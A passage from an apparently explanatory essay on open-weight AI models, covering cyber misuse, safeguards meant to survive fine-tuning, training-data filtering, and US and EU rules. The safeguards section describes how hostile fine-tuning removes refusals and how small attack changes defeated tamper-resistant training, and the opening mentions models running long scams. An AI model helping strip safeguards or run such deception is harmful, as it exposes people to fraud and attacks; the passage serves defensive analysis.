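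The number of disclosures can't settle the question, because each one is a flaw that somebody found and reported, often so that others could fix it, and defenders using a model would raise the number too. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Joshua Saxe, who led AI security work at Meta, argues that AI has so far favoured defenders. But Saxe expects governments to turn models such as GLM and Kimi into powerful cyber weapons. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe also warns that fine-tuned open models could run long romance and investment scams with almost no human supervision. People feared something similar from LLaMA in 2023, but a 2026 model can keep up the deception for weeks. Saxe now runs a security company, which benefits when such warnings are taken seriously.

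Restricting access to Anthropic's first Mythos model couldn't keep the capability from spreading, but it gave defenders a head start of about four months. Anthropic announced the model in April and gave it only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws before GLM-5.3 appeared in August, as Fasano and colleagues report. Uren (2026) therefore went too far in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, which argued in June that open models had overtaken the debate about restricting closed ones.

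### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

If users can train refusals away, a developer might try to make them harder to remove, or avoid teaching the model the dangerous material at all. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues tried the first approach by training Llama 3 8B to resist tampering, and reported that its safeguards held through thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Later that year, Qi and colleagues retested this method and another, and found that small changes to the attack, even a different random seed, could defeat them. Such a safeguard has to withstand every attack tried in the years after release, but its designers can test only a few.

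Removing the material from the training data has produced safeguards that are harder to undo. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text related to biological weapons, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training and did no measurable harm to unrelated abilities. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

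That is still only about 0.05% of the roughly 550 billion tokens the models trained on, so a determined group with the right texts could presumably go further. The filtered models could also use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. They had about a tenth as many weights as LLaMA-65B, and a much larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from related science that the filter left in.

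Filtering also means training a separate model for anyone who legitimately needs the knowledge. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by steering what a model learned about one subject into a set of weights that they could delete afterwards. They used biology articles from Wikipedia and a model with 254 million weights. After the deletion, relearning the subject took seven times as many steps as it did after a standard method for making a trained model forget. In his July statement, Amodei describes newer modular work of this kind by Anthropic and the company AE Studio as promising.

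Filtering training data does little to prevent misuse for hacking, because finding flaws in software takes the same skills as writing it, whereas biological weapons depend on specialised knowledge that a filter can look for. Z.ai describes GLM-5.3 as a general coding model, and filtering out everything useful for an attack would remove most of what makes such a model useful. Thinking Machines Lab hopes data filtering will work only for capabilities that depend on specialised knowledge, and calls even that an open research question.

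### Rules in the United States and the European Union

The United States has no general ban on publishing model weights and requires no licence for it. A January 2025 rule would have controlled exports of the most advanced closed weights but exempted published ones. The Commerce Department announced that May that it would withdraw the rule. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's closed models was, according to The Next Web, the first export control aimed at particular AI models. SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish safety information, whether or not they release the weights.

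Some current proposals would have the government pay for open models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that a ban would leave the field to Chinese models, which people everywhere could still download. Hedlin wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. This would make safer models available, but a criminal could still choose a less safe one.

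The EU's AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source general-purpose models from preparing some of the technical documents required of other developers, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, licences that forbid commercial use don't qualify for the exemption, so LLaMA's original licence would not qualify.

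The exemption ends for models with "systemic risk", whose developers must assess and reduce the dangers and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such risk above 10²⁵ operations of training compute. A common estimate multiplies six operations by the number of weights and the number of training tokens:

6 × 65.3 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.5 × 10²³.

LLaMA-65B's training compute is therefore about one-eighteenth of the threshold. Under the guidelines, people who modify a model take on a developer's duties only if they use more than about a third of the original's training compute. Removing refusals takes far less. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but for open weights such an order can stop only further downloads from the developer.
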